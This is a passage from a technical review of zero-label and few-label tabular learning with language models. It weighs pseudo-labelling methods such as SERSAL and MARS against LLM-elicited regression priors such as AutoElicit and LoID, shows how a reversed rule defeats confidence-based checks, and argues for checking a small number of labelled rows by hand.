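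The stopping set matters most. Without it, SERSAL had a lower AUC than GPT-3.5 alone, both on average and on six of the ten tables. Its AUC on the hepatitis C table fell from 0.851 to 0.474, which is no better than guessing on a test set with about 12 infected patients. But this compares stopping at a sensible point with training for 100 passes. A version that used randomly chosen pseudo-labels to decide when to stop would have shown whether the language model's confidence mattered, or only stopping early.

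Yan and colleagues justify the stopping set with charts showing that, on all ten tables, GPT-3.5's most confident scores were generally its most accurate. But GPT-3.5 had some skill on all of these tables, and Ren and colleagues found that confidence is informative mainly on tasks a model already does well.

### What the random table can show

Yan and colleagues generated a table called "Fake" to imitate a subject about which GPT-3.5 knows nothing. The table had 1,000 rows, six random columns and a random yes-or-no label.

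| Method | AUC on Fake |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 0.463 |
| SERSAL | 0.387 |
| FT-Transformer trained on the random labels | 0.553 |
| "Random guessing" | 0.539 |

According to Yan and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was highly confident in wrong labels, and SERSAL could not detect "such totally misleading bias". They conclude that SERSAL works only if the language model has some knowledge of the subject.

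The conclusion is sensible, but these AUCs are poor evidence for it. Neither GPT-3.5 nor SERSAL had access to the labels, which were unrelated to the columns. The expected AUC is therefore 0.5 for any set of scores, however confident, and a bias can't make predictions systematically worse than guessing because there is no pattern for it to contradict.

The results have to be due to chance or some flaw in how the table was made. With 200 test rows, half of them positive, the AUC of random scores has a standard deviation of about 0.041. GPT-3.5's 0.463 is within one standard deviation of 0.5. SERSAL's 0.387 is 2.8 standard deviations below 0.5, and a result at least that far from 0.5 in either direction would happen by chance about once in 170 tests. The drop of 0.076 between the two methods is weaker evidence against chance, because the difference in AUC between two unrelated rankings has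 a standard deviation of about 0.058. Yan and colleagues don't give the share of positive labels. If it was only 10%, the standard deviation for a single AUC would be 0.068 and SERSAL's result would be unremarkable.

Calibration could reveal the problem on such a table. If GPT-3.5 labelled random rows with an average confidence of 0.9 and was right about half the time, its ECE would be about 0.4. Yan and colleagues published the accuracy at each level of confidence for the medical tables but not for Fake, so the only evidence of high confidence on Fake is a single sentence without numbers. The claim is still believable, given how confident tuned models were about who had moved house.

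The row called "random guessing" is also puzzling, because Yan and colleagues never define it. It can't mean random scores, whose results would average 0.5. On the COVID-19 table it reaches 0.716, though with 1,087 test rows the results of random scores would have a standard deviation of only about 0.022. On Adult, with nearly 10,000 test rows, it reaches 0.587, more than 12 standard deviations above 0.5. It could refer to a network with random, untrained weights, whose scores would still depend on the columns and so could be related to the outcome by chance.

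A table without signal is also the mildest kind of unfamiliar table, because a bad method can do harm there only through false confidence. Results on Fake therefore can't show how SERSAL would do on a table whose signal is absent from the language model's training text or contradicts it.

SERSAL's own check would probably not have flagged the Fake table. If GPT-3.5 simply gave higher scores to rows with larger numbers, for example, the small network would easily learn that rule and agree with GPT-3.5 on the stopping set. The check would then give a high AUC even though the table's labels are random.

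### A reversed rule passes every check

The damage is greatest when the language model is consistently wrong. In an extreme version of the clinic that sees young people only on referral, every patient under 50 has the disease and no older patient does. A language model that follows the general medical literature gives each older patient a score of 0.95 and each younger patient a score of 0.05.

Every score is then confident enough for the stopping set. The small network can reproduce all the labels from one column, age, so their losses are equally low and the filter removes nothing. The network's AUC is 1.0 against the stopping set but 0 against the patients' true condition. In step 3, sharpening brings the scores to within a trillionth of 0 or 1, and the language model trains on these scores, which repeat its own error.

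The filter can even make the labels less accurate. Suppose the language model applies the reversed rule to 900 of 1,000 patients and labels the other 100 correctly, with no pattern in the columns that the network can learn. Those 100 labels don't fit the reversed rule, so they have the highest losses. The filter discards them, and the accuracy of the labels falls from 10% to 0%.

In general, a small model that learns the majority label among similar rows amplifies that label, whether it is right or wrong. It can be right about every patient if 70% of the labels in each group of similar patients are right, and wrong about every patient if only 30% are. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) derives a related result in a mathematical model where a student trained on the teacher's top answer predicts correctly only under the same condition as the teacher. The paper proposes training on several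 candidate answers per row instead, but this gives the student no information in a yes-or-no task, because the top two candidates are always "yes" and "no".

DivideMix has the same weakness. If its filter wrongly accepts a label, the network fits that label, the loss on it stays low, and the filter keeps accepting it. Training two networks guards against this when they make different mistakes, but not when both learn from the same reversed labels.

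Language models' errors tend to follow patterns. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, compared language models' labelling errors with the artificial errors that researchers had mostly used to test methods for learning from unreliable labels. In a task about the relationship between two words, about half the labels were wrong in each case. The artificial errors were spread evenly or followed a simple scheme, whereas the language models confused related classes, and three different models did so in similar ways. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites a benchmark in which real labelling errors, including those of language models, were considerably harder to overcome than simulated ones.

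Ye and colleagues' own method looks up the labels of similar texts to find better candidates for each label. It improved text classifiers trained on zero-shot labels by about 7% on average. But it assumes that the labels of similar examples are usually correct, and at the reversed clinic, similar patients all have the wrong label too.

### More labels, or labels for the doubtful rows

Collecting more pseudo-labels doesn't remove a shared mistake. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, split the small model's error into two parts:

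$$\text{error} \approx \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_S) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(P_S \,\|\, \hat{P})\bigr].$$

Here $P$ stands for the true label probabilities, $P_S$ for the probabilities with which the language model assigns the labels, and $\hat{P}$ for the probabilities the small model learns. KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. More pseudo-labels shrink the second part but don't change the first.

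This doesn't rule out gains like SERSAL's. If a language model mislabels 30% of rows at random, the small model learns scores of about 0.7 and 0.3 where the true probabilities are 1 and 0. Those scores rank every row correctly, although they are badly calibrated. When the mistakes follow a reversed rule, the ranking is wrong as well.

Lu and Smith tested small text classifiers trained on labels from two open Qwen2.5 models. For film reviews, these labels were nearly as good as true ones. For political statements from party manifestos, the classifiers were 83.6% accurate with true labels and 71.5% accurate with the larger model's labels. All five runs gave the same prediction for 82% of the manifesto statements with true labels, compared with 30% with the larger model's labels.

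They then replaced some of the language model's labels with true ones to test how well its confidence identifies mistakes. When they replaced the labels about which the model was least certain, average accuracy rose slightly on the film reviews and fell slightly on the other three datasets, including the manifestos (71.1%). Replacing labels that changed when the prompt contained different examples raised accuracy on the manifestos to 81.6%. The two fixes may have used different numbers of true labels, so the comparison is not exact, but the low-confidence labels were evidently not the ones that reduced accuracy most.

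### Fifty labels and a corrected formula

Asano, Kozuno and Baba (2025) are more optimistic. In *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning*, they say their method works even where a language model lacks knowledge, because it uses the model only for the first labels and then relies on patterns in the data. They tested it on text and protein classification, not on ordinary tables.

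The language model's labels divide the rows into a pseudo-positive group and a pseudo-negative one. Let $\theta_p$ and $\theta_n$ be the shares of truly positive rows in these groups, and $\pi$ the share in the whole dataset. Instead of treating the labels as correct, the classifier minimises

$$\frac{\pi\bigl[(1-\theta_n)R_p^+ - (1-\theta_p)R_n^+\bigr] + (1-\pi)\bigl[\theta_p R_n^- - \theta_n R_p^-\bigr]}{\theta_p - \theta_n},$$

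where $R_p^+$ is the average loss from calling the pseudo-positive rows positive, $R_p^-$ is the loss from calling them negative, and $R_n^+$ and $R_n^-$ are the same for the other group. If the three shares are right, this equals the loss on the true labels on average. (The version that Asano and colleagues use also limits the effect of the negative terms, which can cause overfitting.) The classifier relabels all the rows, and the process repeats.

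The method assumes that $\theta_p$ is larger than $\theta_n$, meaning that the language model has the direction right. But Asano and colleagues estimate the two shares from 50 labelled rows, and with these estimates the method can correct a reversed rule. Suppose half of all rows are positive, but the language model has the rule backwards, so that $\theta_p$ is 0.1 and $\theta_n$ is 0.9. The formula then gives a weight of 0.56 to $R_p^-$ and $R_n^+$, and −0.06 to the other two. The classifier therefore learns to call the pseudo-positive rows negative and the pseudo-negative rows positive, which is correct. A user who had no labels and assumed that $\theta_p$ was larger would get a classifier that repeats the reversed rule.

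So the method could overcome a reversed rule, but only because of the 50 labels. If the two shares are equal, the denominator is zero and the method has nothing to refine. Asano and colleagues expect limited gains when the initial accuracy is near 50%, though they found no clear threshold. Their method improved GPT-4o's protein labels, which started at about 55% accuracy, but barely improved a small Gemma model's fake-news labels, which started at about 60%.

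Asano and colleagues also compared their method with one that accepts only the classifier's most confident predictions as labels for the next round. The confidence-based method worked on fake news with labels from a Llama model, but failed on Romanian satire and on judging whether answers were safe, where training directly on the initial labels also did badly. They conclude that filtering by confidence can't remove bad labels effectively when too many of the initial ones are wrong.

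### Asking for rules or curves instead of scores

Two methods from 2026 use no labels and don't ask the language model to score individual rows. *Marginal Response Surface Elicitation for Zero-Label Tabular Learning* introduces MARS, which takes up to seven typical values of each numeric column and asks the language model to rate how strongly each value supports a positive outcome, from −3 to 3. The model also rates the importance of each column from 0 to 10. MARS asks five times and takes the median of each rating.

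Joining the points gives a curve $f_j$ for each column $j$, and a row's score is the weighted sum

$$s(x) = \sum_j w_j f_j(x_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the column's importance divided by 10. For a bank's telephone campaign, a call of 633 seconds had a support of 1.70 and one of 206 seconds had 0.07, because long calls suggest interest. (A bank deciding whom to call wouldn't yet know how long the call will last, so this column makes the task look easier than it is.)

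With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MARS had an average AUC of 0.741 across eight tables, compared with 0.721 when the model scored each row directly. The gain was larger with the small Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.575 to 0.671. DeepSeek did poorly on the soybean yields table, one of the eight, where MARS reached 0.586 and direct scoring 0.593. That test used only 64 rows, so the AUC of random scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.07, and neither result is clearly better than guessing.

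MARS relies on the language model's assumptions about direction, although it doesn't use the model's confidence to select rows. A model that associates older age with more disease will probably draw a rising curve all five times, and the median of five rising curves also rises. With MARS, a doctor at the reversed clinic could spot this mistake immediately by looking at the age curve, whereas the same mistake spread over thousands of risk scores is easy to miss.

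In *Zero-Shot Tabular Learning via Hypergraph Reasoning with LLMs*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ask GPT-4o for rules instead. It writes 20 rules for each outcome, such as "insulin above 150 and body mass index above 30", and a row's score for an outcome is the number of that outcome's rules it satisfies. GPT-4o also writes rules that put similar rows into overlapping groups, a structure called a hypergraph. The method, TabHGR+, then spreads the results of each rule within these groups.

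If a patient doesn't satisfy a diabetes rule but belongs to two groups in which 80% and 60% of the members do, the first pass replaces the patient's value of 0 with 0.7 times the groups' average of 0.7, or 0.49. TabHGR+ gives more weight to groups that make the spread values agree better with the predicted labels. It measures this agreement only on the half of the rows where the rules were most decisive, using those confident predictions in place of true labels, as SERSAL does.

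| Table | Rules only | Rules spread within groups | Groups weighted by confident rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine | 0.736 | 0.743 | 0.751 |
| Heart | 0.878 | 0.900 | 0.911 |
| Myocardial | 0.586 | 0.587 | 0.613 |
| Credit-G | 0.552 | 0.546 | 0.529 |

The refinement helps on average, but on Credit-G, where the rules were barely better than guessing, each step lowers the AUC. Randomly chosen groups did better there, with an AUC of 0.564. This is consistent with confident rows being a bad guide on tasks the model does badly. The evidence is only suggestive, because scores on Credit-G varied by about 0.02 between runs and the refinement still helped on Myocardial despite a weak start. Lee, Kim and colleagues warn that spreading can amplify biased rules.

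The evidence is also mixed on whether rules and curves work better than direct scoring. In the TabHGR+ tests, GPT-4o's rules alone beat two older methods of prompting row by row. In the MARS tests, direct scoring by a newer model (0.721) beat decision trees written by the same model (0.631). Grushina and colleagues likewise found that direct prompting matched or beat two methods that turn a language model's knowledge into rules or trees. The choice of language model and prompt may matter more than the form in which the model gives its knowledge.

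### Checking twenty rows by hand

All the methods that use no labels leave the same question open, and a few labels can often answer it cheaply. Suppose a language model's pseudo-labels have an average confidence of 0.9, which amounts to a claim that about 90% of them are right. The user picks 20 at random, finds the true outcomes and counts how many match. If the claim is true, the chance of 10 or fewer matches is

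$$\sum_{k=0}^{10} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.9^k\, 0.1^{20-k} \approx 0.000007.$$

That is about 1 in 140,000, so a result of 10 out of 20 refutes the claim. The table below gives the chance of other results and the range of true accuracies consistent with each.

| Correct out of 20 | Chance of so few if 90% are right | Plausible true accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 61% | 68–99% |
| 15 | 4% | 51–91% |
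| 10 | 0.0007% | 27–73% |
| 2 | Practically zero | 1–32% |

Treating 15 or fewer correct as a failure would catch pseudo-labels that are no better than a coin toss more than 99% of the time, and labels that are 70% accurate about three-quarters of the time. A result of 18 rules out guessing, though it doesn't prove that the labels are 90% accurate. A result of 2 suggests that the rule is reversed, which the user can fix by swapping the labels.

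This would have exposed the Fake table, since about half of any 20 random labels would match. It would also have revealed Qwen's overconfidence about the kidney patients.

Counting matches is not enough when one outcome is rare. If 97% of patients survive, pseudo-labels that predict survival for everyone will pass the test but contain no information about individual patients. A better test is to label some rows with high scores and some with low scores, then compare the number of positive outcomes in each group. At the clinic where 90% of the young patients and 10% of the old ones are ill, ten rows with high scores would contain about one sick patient, and ten with low scores about nine. If the scores were unrelated to the disease, a difference at least this large in the wrong direction would occur about once in 1,800 tries. For an outcome as rare as death in hospital, both groups of ten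 might contain no positive rows, so the user would need more labels.

Yan and colleagues already suggest checking against expert labels as one of three ways to decide whether to continue SERSAL. They recommend it "if budget permits", but 20 labels are a small expense compared with the harm a reversed model could do in a hospital.

Once those labels exist, the user can do more than accept or reject the pseudo-labels. They can give the labels to a table model such as TabPFN-3 Plus, or give a small model the language model's knowledge as a prior, which even a few labelled rows can start to correct.

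## Priors that labelled data can overrule: transfer into small regression models

A regression model's coefficients are the weights it gives to its columns. With ten columns and only 20 labelled patients, the data leave the coefficients very uncertain. A language model can help without predicting anything about individual patients. The user asks it to estimate the direction and size of each column's effect on the outcome, along with the uncertainty of each estimate, and uses the answers as priors for the coefficients. Bayes' rule then combines the priors with the labelled rows, weighting each by its precision.

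The prior is usually a bell curve centred on the language model's best guess, with the uncertainty as its standard deviation. Users normally standardise the columns first, so a coefficient of 1 means the outcome rises by 1 when the column rises by one standard deviation.

### How long a wrong prior lasts

Suppose the true coefficient for age is −1, the outcome has a noise variance of 1, and the language model believes the coefficient is +1 with standard deviation $\tau$. Suppose also that the $n$ labelled rows, taken alone, would give exactly −1. The prior then counts for as much as $1/\tau^2$ rows, and the estimate is

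$$\hat\beta = \frac{1/\tau^2 - n}{1/\tau^2 + n}.$$

If the standard deviation is 0.2, the prior is worth 25 rows and the estimate is $(25-n)/(25+n)$. After ten rows the estimate is +0.43, with a 95% interval of about 0.10 to 0.76. The interval excludes both zero and the true value of −1, so the user would conclude with some confidence that the effect is positive. The estimate has the correct sign only after more than 25 rows, and the interval doesn't reach −1 until about 626 rows.

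With a standard deviation of 1, the prior carries as much weight as one labelled row. Ten labelled rows then give an estimate of −0.82, with an interval of −1.41 to −0.23.

A wide prior is safer, but it loses most of the benefit when the language model is right. The table compares the two widths for a good guess (−0.8) and a bad one (+1). The error is the average squared distance from the true value over many samples of ten rows.

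| Prior | Estimate after ten rows | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | 0.100 |
| −0.8, standard deviation 0.2 | −0.86 | 0.029 |
| −0.8, standard deviation 1 | −0.98 | 0.083 |
| +1, standard deviation 0.2 | +0.43 | 2.05 |
| +1, standard deviation 1 | −0.82 | 0.116 |

Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, give the general condition for uncorrelated columns: a prior beats having none at every sample size if its centre is off by no more than about 1.4 times its standard deviation. A confident prior therefore has to be nearly right, and the language model's stated uncertainty matters as much as its best guess.

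### Asking for numbers, or reading token probabilities

In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) ask the language model for a mean and standard deviation for every coefficient. They repeat the request with 100 rephrased prompts and combine the 100 normal distributions into one prior.

Their most convincing test used private data, so the language models could not have memorised the rows. Sensors recorded the daily activity of people with dementia at home, and the regression predicted urinary tract infections from 371 labelled days. Priors from all three language models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a small DeepSeek-R1, all now old) beat a generic prior centred on zero at every number of labels. With a language model's prior, the regression needed about 15 labels to reach an accuracy that took another 220 days of label collection with the generic prior.

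The alternative is to put the labelled rows in the prompt and let the language model predict. Capstick and colleagues inferred the coefficients GPT-3.5 Turbo seemed to be using when it predicted this way. These were often close to zero and differed from the coefficients the model gave when asked for them. Its response to labelled rows was consistent with Bayes' rule on only one of the two tables they could check. A regression always follows the rule. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the weight that newer models gave their own priors inside a prompt varied widely.

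LoID, a method from January 2026, gets its priors from token probabilities instead. Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, give an open model unfinished sentences such as "The impact of age on income is" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word:

$$\text{score} = \log \frac{P(\text{positive})}{P(\text{negative})}.$$

They use ten phrasings for each column. The average score becomes the centre of the prior, and the standard deviation of the scores becomes its width. If "positive" is between three and five times as likely as "negative" in every phrasing, the prior is centred near 1.4 with a standard deviation below 0.3.

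Both numbers are questionable. The score measures how strongly the model prefers one word, which may not match the size of the effect. The width measures how well the model's answers agree across phrasings, so a consistently wrong model produces a narrow prior.

Rezaeimanesh and colleagues trained regressions on an unrepresentative part of each of 15 tables and tested them on the full range of people or cases. On Adult, the AUC was 0.414 without a prior, 0.745 with LoID, and 0.809 with representative training data. On average, LoID closed 42% of the gap between training without a prior and training on representative data, and it beat AutoElicit on 11 of the 15 tables. But the researchers had used Adult and three other tables, including Stroke, to choose the language model and the number of phrasings. These choices can change the results substantially. On Stroke, the AUC fell from 0.69 with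 ten phrasings to 0.39 with 15.

LoID failed worst on a table about the output of a power plant, where its mean squared error was 509.9, about the same as with no prior. A generic prior gave an error of 23.6, nearly as good as the 21.2 from representative data. According to Rezaeimanesh and colleagues, the model got the direction of the effects right but was confident about the wrong sizes. This is plausible because a ratio of word probabilities has no connection to megawatts.

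On a bank's marketing data, LoID lowered the AUC from 0.780 to 0.652. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge, because the scores for many columns were close to zero. But missing knowledge alone shouldn't lower the AUC that much, since a wide prior centred on zero left it at 0.780. More likely, some priors were narrow as well as uninformative, and held coefficients near zero even though the data showed that those columns mattered.

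### Stated uncertainty is usually too small

*Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) found that language models could suggest the correct direction for different associations, but their moderately informative priors were often too confident. Newer models are also overconfident. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 400 population statistics such as disease rates and salaries, each with a 95% interval. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and settings.

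If the errors follow a bell curve, 44% coverage means they are about 3.4 times as large as the model implied, and 9% means about 17 times. A stated standard deviation of 0.2 should then have been between 0.7 and 3.4. Larger models did better (42.6% coverage for Claude Opus 4.5, 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5). More reasoning widened the intervals relative to the estimates but didn't improve their coverage overall.

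Hobor and colleagues corrected the intervals with conformal prediction. They took 30% of the questions, divided each error by the width of the model's interval, and found the multiple of the width that covered about 95% of the errors. If that multiple is 3, an estimate of 40% with an interval ten points wide becomes 40% plus or minus 30 points. Coverage rose to about 95% for most combinations of model and subject. But the method needs questions with known answers, and a user who already knew some of the true coefficients would hardly need a prior for them. In a regression, the labelled rows have to correct the prior instead.

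### The controlled audit

Tests can easily favour elicited priors too much, because the tables are often famous and a generic prior centred on zero with standard deviation 1 is a weak baseline. In November 2026, Zou and Liu published an audit designed to avoid both problems. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for priors and compared them with the best of several conventional methods, some of which use the data to decide how strongly to shrink coefficients towards zero. They repeated each comparison on 100 random selections of training rows.

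One table could not have been in any model's training data. It contained 1,434 home sales in New York City from May and June 2026. The results with 20 labelled rows, measured as root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error), were:

| Table | Best conventional method | Language model's prior | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York home sales, 2026 | 1.074 | 1.011 | −5.8% |
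| California homes, simulated prices | 0.714 | 0.691 | −3.2% |
| Diabetes progression | 0.852 | 0.846 | −0.8% |
| California homes, real prices | 1.726 | 2.162 | +25% |

The New York advantage shrank to 2.2% with 50 labelled rows and disappeared by 100. A few unusual homes can also decide whether a prior seems to help. When Zou and Liu left out test rows far from the training data, the two methods tied in New York, and the language model's prior went from a bad result on real California prices to the best one.

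Zou and Liu then chose further tables by a rule fixed in advance, which gave 18 distinct problems. With 20 labelled rows, the prior from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reduced the error on six of them by 1.7% to 7.4%. The difference was small on eight, and on the other four the prior increased the error by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four were synthetic tables whose descriptions were unrelated to how the numbers were generated, and a model should give a vague prior in such cases. The audit didn't test Claude on these 18 problems, so a stronger model might do better.

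When Zou and Liu removed the column names, Claude gave every coefficient a centre of zero and a standard deviation of 1, every time. This prior was suitably vague, in contrast to the confident row-by-row predictions elsewhere. Gemini also gave centres at or near zero, but its standard deviations were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, which implies that the effects are small. When asked to guess anyway, Gemini used a fixed pattern in which the first coefficient was positive, the second usually negative, and so on, and its signs were right 52% of the time.

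These models thus handle obvious gaps in their knowledge better than wrong labels. In another test, Zou and Liu used neutral column names and attached the true descriptions to the wrong columns. Gemini's prior followed the descriptions in all 20 rearrangements. One of these priors gave errors 10% higher than the generic prior on the New York data.

Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one, because the errors in the elicited centres correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rephrased prompts and the two companies' models. Treating the answers as independent makes the estimate worse by making the prior too narrow. If 20 answers all put the age coefficient at +1 with a standard deviation of 1, combining them as independent evidence gives a standard deviation of 0.22. Ten labelled rows then move the estimate only to +0.33, compared with −0.82 when the prior uses one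 answer. AutoElicit avoids this by averaging the bell curves instead of multiplying them, but its 100 rephrasings probably add little accuracy.

Much of the shared error on the California data arose because language models tend to report how a column relates to price overall, while a regression needs the column's effect with the other columns held fixed. Larger homes tend to have more bedrooms and higher prices, so bedrooms go with high prices overall. But among homes with the same floor area, an extra bedroom could easily lower the price. Zou and Liu gave Gemini the correlations between columns and told it to hold the other columns fixed, but this barely changed its answers on real California prices.

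### Letting the labelled rows set the width

The coefficients' stated 95% intervals were as unreliable as those for population statistics. They covered all of Claude's coefficients for diabetes progression but only 10% of Gemini's for a breast cancer table. Zou and Liu therefore also tested a version that keeps the language model's centres and chooses the width under which the observed labels are most probable. With $p$ uncorrelated columns and noise variance $\sigma^2$, that width is

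$$\hat\tau^2 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}(z_j - m_j)^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right),$$

where $z_j$ is the coefficient that the labelled rows suggest on their own and $m_j$ is the language model's guess. The first term is the average squared disagreement between the two, and the second is the disagreement that noise alone would produce.

In the age example, with one column, a disagreement of 2 and ten rows, $\hat\tau^2 = 4 - 0.1 = 3.9$. The estimate becomes −0.95, compared with +0.43 when the language model set the width to 0.2. The protection is weaker when one wrong guess sits among many right ones, because all the coefficients share a width. If nine other guesses are exactly right, the average squared disagreement falls to 0.4, $\hat\tau^2$ is 0.3, and the estimate for age is only −0.50.

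Zou and Liu measured the protection on simulated tables with random true coefficients, which made the language model's priors wrong by design. With 20 rows, Claude's own prior widths gave a log loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true outcome) 0.095 higher than the generic prior did. Widths set by the data cut that increase to 0.023, and a mixture of the language model's prior and a generic one, weighted by how well each explains the labels, cut it to 0.010. Where the language models' priors were good, Claude's and Gemini's own widths gave errors only 0.5% to 2.5% lower than widths set by the data.

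On the external problems, the mixture was never more than 7.5% worse than the best option in the comparison. The mixture is less safe than this figure suggests, because the comparison evidently left out the stronger conventional methods. On one simulated medical table, the mixture counted as the best option, but the version with data-set widths was 8.5% worse than the best conventional method.

### Cross-validation and its blind spot

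Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, published a related method in October 2026 for a harder situation, in which the labelled rows come from one population and the model will serve another. They collected 50 sets of coefficients from each of 12 language model variants. The average of a variant's 50 answers for column $j$ gives the centre $\mu_j$, and their standard deviation gives $s_j$. The regression then minimises

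$$\text{loss on the labelled rows} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j \frac{(\beta_j - \mu_j)^2}{s_j^2}.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the whole prior. With $s_j = 1$ in the age example, $\lambda = 25$ reproduces the confident prior and $\lambda = 1$ the wide one. To choose between them, cross-validation splits the labelled rows into five parts, fits the model on four, tests it on the fifth, repeats this for every part and keeps the $\lambda$ that predicts best. If the prior is misleading, a model fitted with a large $\lambda$ predicts the held-out rows badly, so cross-validation selects a smaller $\lambda$ and the prior loses influence.

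The table shows the average improvement on the new population over ordinary regression that pulls coefficients towards zero. The first two rows give the reduction in mean squared error, and the other three give the reduction in log loss. "Centre only" does not use the spread of the answers, so it pulls every coefficient with equal strength.

| Table | Trained on | Tested on | Training rows | Centre only | Centre and spread |
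|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston home values | Newer housing | Older housing | 284 | −0.2% | +7.4% |
| Cancer deaths by county | US South | Rest of the US | 1,106 | +2.4% | +1.1% |
| Heart disease | Cleveland | Hungary and Switzerland | 242 | +12.2% | +10.8% |
| Diabetes | Age 29 and under | Over 29 | 316 | +3.4% | +3.5% |
| Adult (income) | Private sector | Other sectors | 27,124 | 0.0% | −0.05% |

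The heart disease prior barely changed how the model ranked patients, but it made the predicted probabilities more accurate, which is what users of risk scores need. Results varied widely from one use of the method to the next. On heart disease, the centre-only version ranged from 1.7% worse to 39% better.

On three of the four tables where the prior helped, it improved predictions for the original population at least as much as for the new one. On those three, it was making up for a shortage of labelled rows, and the information it added wasn't specific to the change of population. On the fourth table, cancer deaths, the best single fit gained 3.9% outside the South and only 0.1% within it.

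To check that the content of the priors mattered, Langseth and colleagues moved the elicited numbers to the wrong columns or flipped their signs at random. The real prior clearly beat these corrupted versions in 20 of 24 comparisons. However, the researchers' prompts included hints about the expected signs of the main coefficients, so the test can't show how many signs the language models would have got right unaided.

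Cross-validation was also poor at choosing among the priors. On the Boston data, the 48 combinations of language model and type of prior ranged from 2.3% worse than ordinary regression to 11.2% better, and cross-validation picked one that was 2.7% better. The runner-up's score was practically the same.

One prior in the Boston test was nearly impossible for the data to overrule. Claude Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same value in all 50 answers for four of the 11 coefficients. Their spread was zero, which would have made the formula divide by zero, so the researchers added a tiny constant (0.00000001). The resulting penalty was so large that it fixed those four coefficients at the model's values. Langseth and colleagues point out that identical answers may reflect stable knowledge of the subject or recall of a familiar dataset, and that nobody can tell which from the answers. The Boston table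 has been a standard teaching example for decades. Fixing the coefficients worked well there, but on an unfamiliar table, identical answers could lock in a mistake.

More fundamentally, cross-validation tests the prior only on the population that supplied the labels. In the earlier example of two clinics, older patients are sicker at the first, while the second sees young people only on referral. If a user at the second clinic has labelled records only from the first, cross-validation will not reveal a problem with the language model's prior that age raises risk, because the prior fits those records. Both the prior and the data then give the wrong direction for the effect of age at the second clinic, and no choice of $\lambda$ can fix that.

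The opposite mistake happens when the language model is right about the new population but the old records disagree, because cross-validation then reduces the weight of the correct belief. On Adult, it lowered $\lambda$ until the prior had practically no effect. Langseth and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean either that the prior was useless or that its benefit didn't show up in the private-sector data. If the relationship has changed, only labels from the new population can show whether the prior helps.

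### What priors gain over pseudo-labels, and what they cost

Pseudo-labels can be thought of as a prior with a hidden and usually extreme confidence. Suppose a user trains the age regression on 1,000 pseudo-labelled rows that follow the wrong rule (+1) and ten correctly labelled rows (−1), all counted equally. The estimate is

$$\frac{1{,}000 - 10}{1{,}010} \approx +0.98,$$

the same as from a prior with a standard deviation of 0.03. More unlabelled rows make the mistake harder to correct, although they contain no new evidence about it. With an explicit prior, the user chooses the width, and every true label reduces the prior's influence.

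As with the curves from MARS, a doctor can spot a coefficient with the wrong sign. Experts can also add knowledge in plain language. Capstick and colleagues told the language models three facts about urinary infections, including that patients get up more often at night, and the matching coefficients moved in the right direction. The language model needs only the column descriptions, so private rows can stay private, and the computation it needs doesn't grow with the number of rows.

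Direct comparisons are scarce. AutoElicit beat an earlier method in which a language model invents rows and labels them, but that method differs from SERSAL, which labels a user's real records.

The main drawback is that the approach needs true labels from the right population. Without labels, the regression just reproduces the language model's priors, and once 50 to 100 labelled rows are available, a conventional method often does as well. The useful range in the audit was around 20 to 50 rows, and even there the gain over the best conventional method was usually a few per cent.

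The models are also simple. A linear regression can't represent the danger of both very low and very high blood pressure unless someone adds a column for it, whereas a network trained on pseudo-labels can learn such a curve. Users who only want predictions could also use a table model such as TabPFN, which doesn't provide coefficients that a doctor could check. In the audit's tests with 20 labelled rows, a 2025 version of TabPFN had errors 5% to 10% higher than the best prior-based method on three of the four tables. On real California prices, its error was less than half that of the best conventional regression.

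Finally, the columns need names or descriptions that mean something to the language model. If the names are a company's internal codes, the best the model can give is a wide prior centred on zero, as Claude did when its columns had no names. Everything else has to come from the labelled rows.
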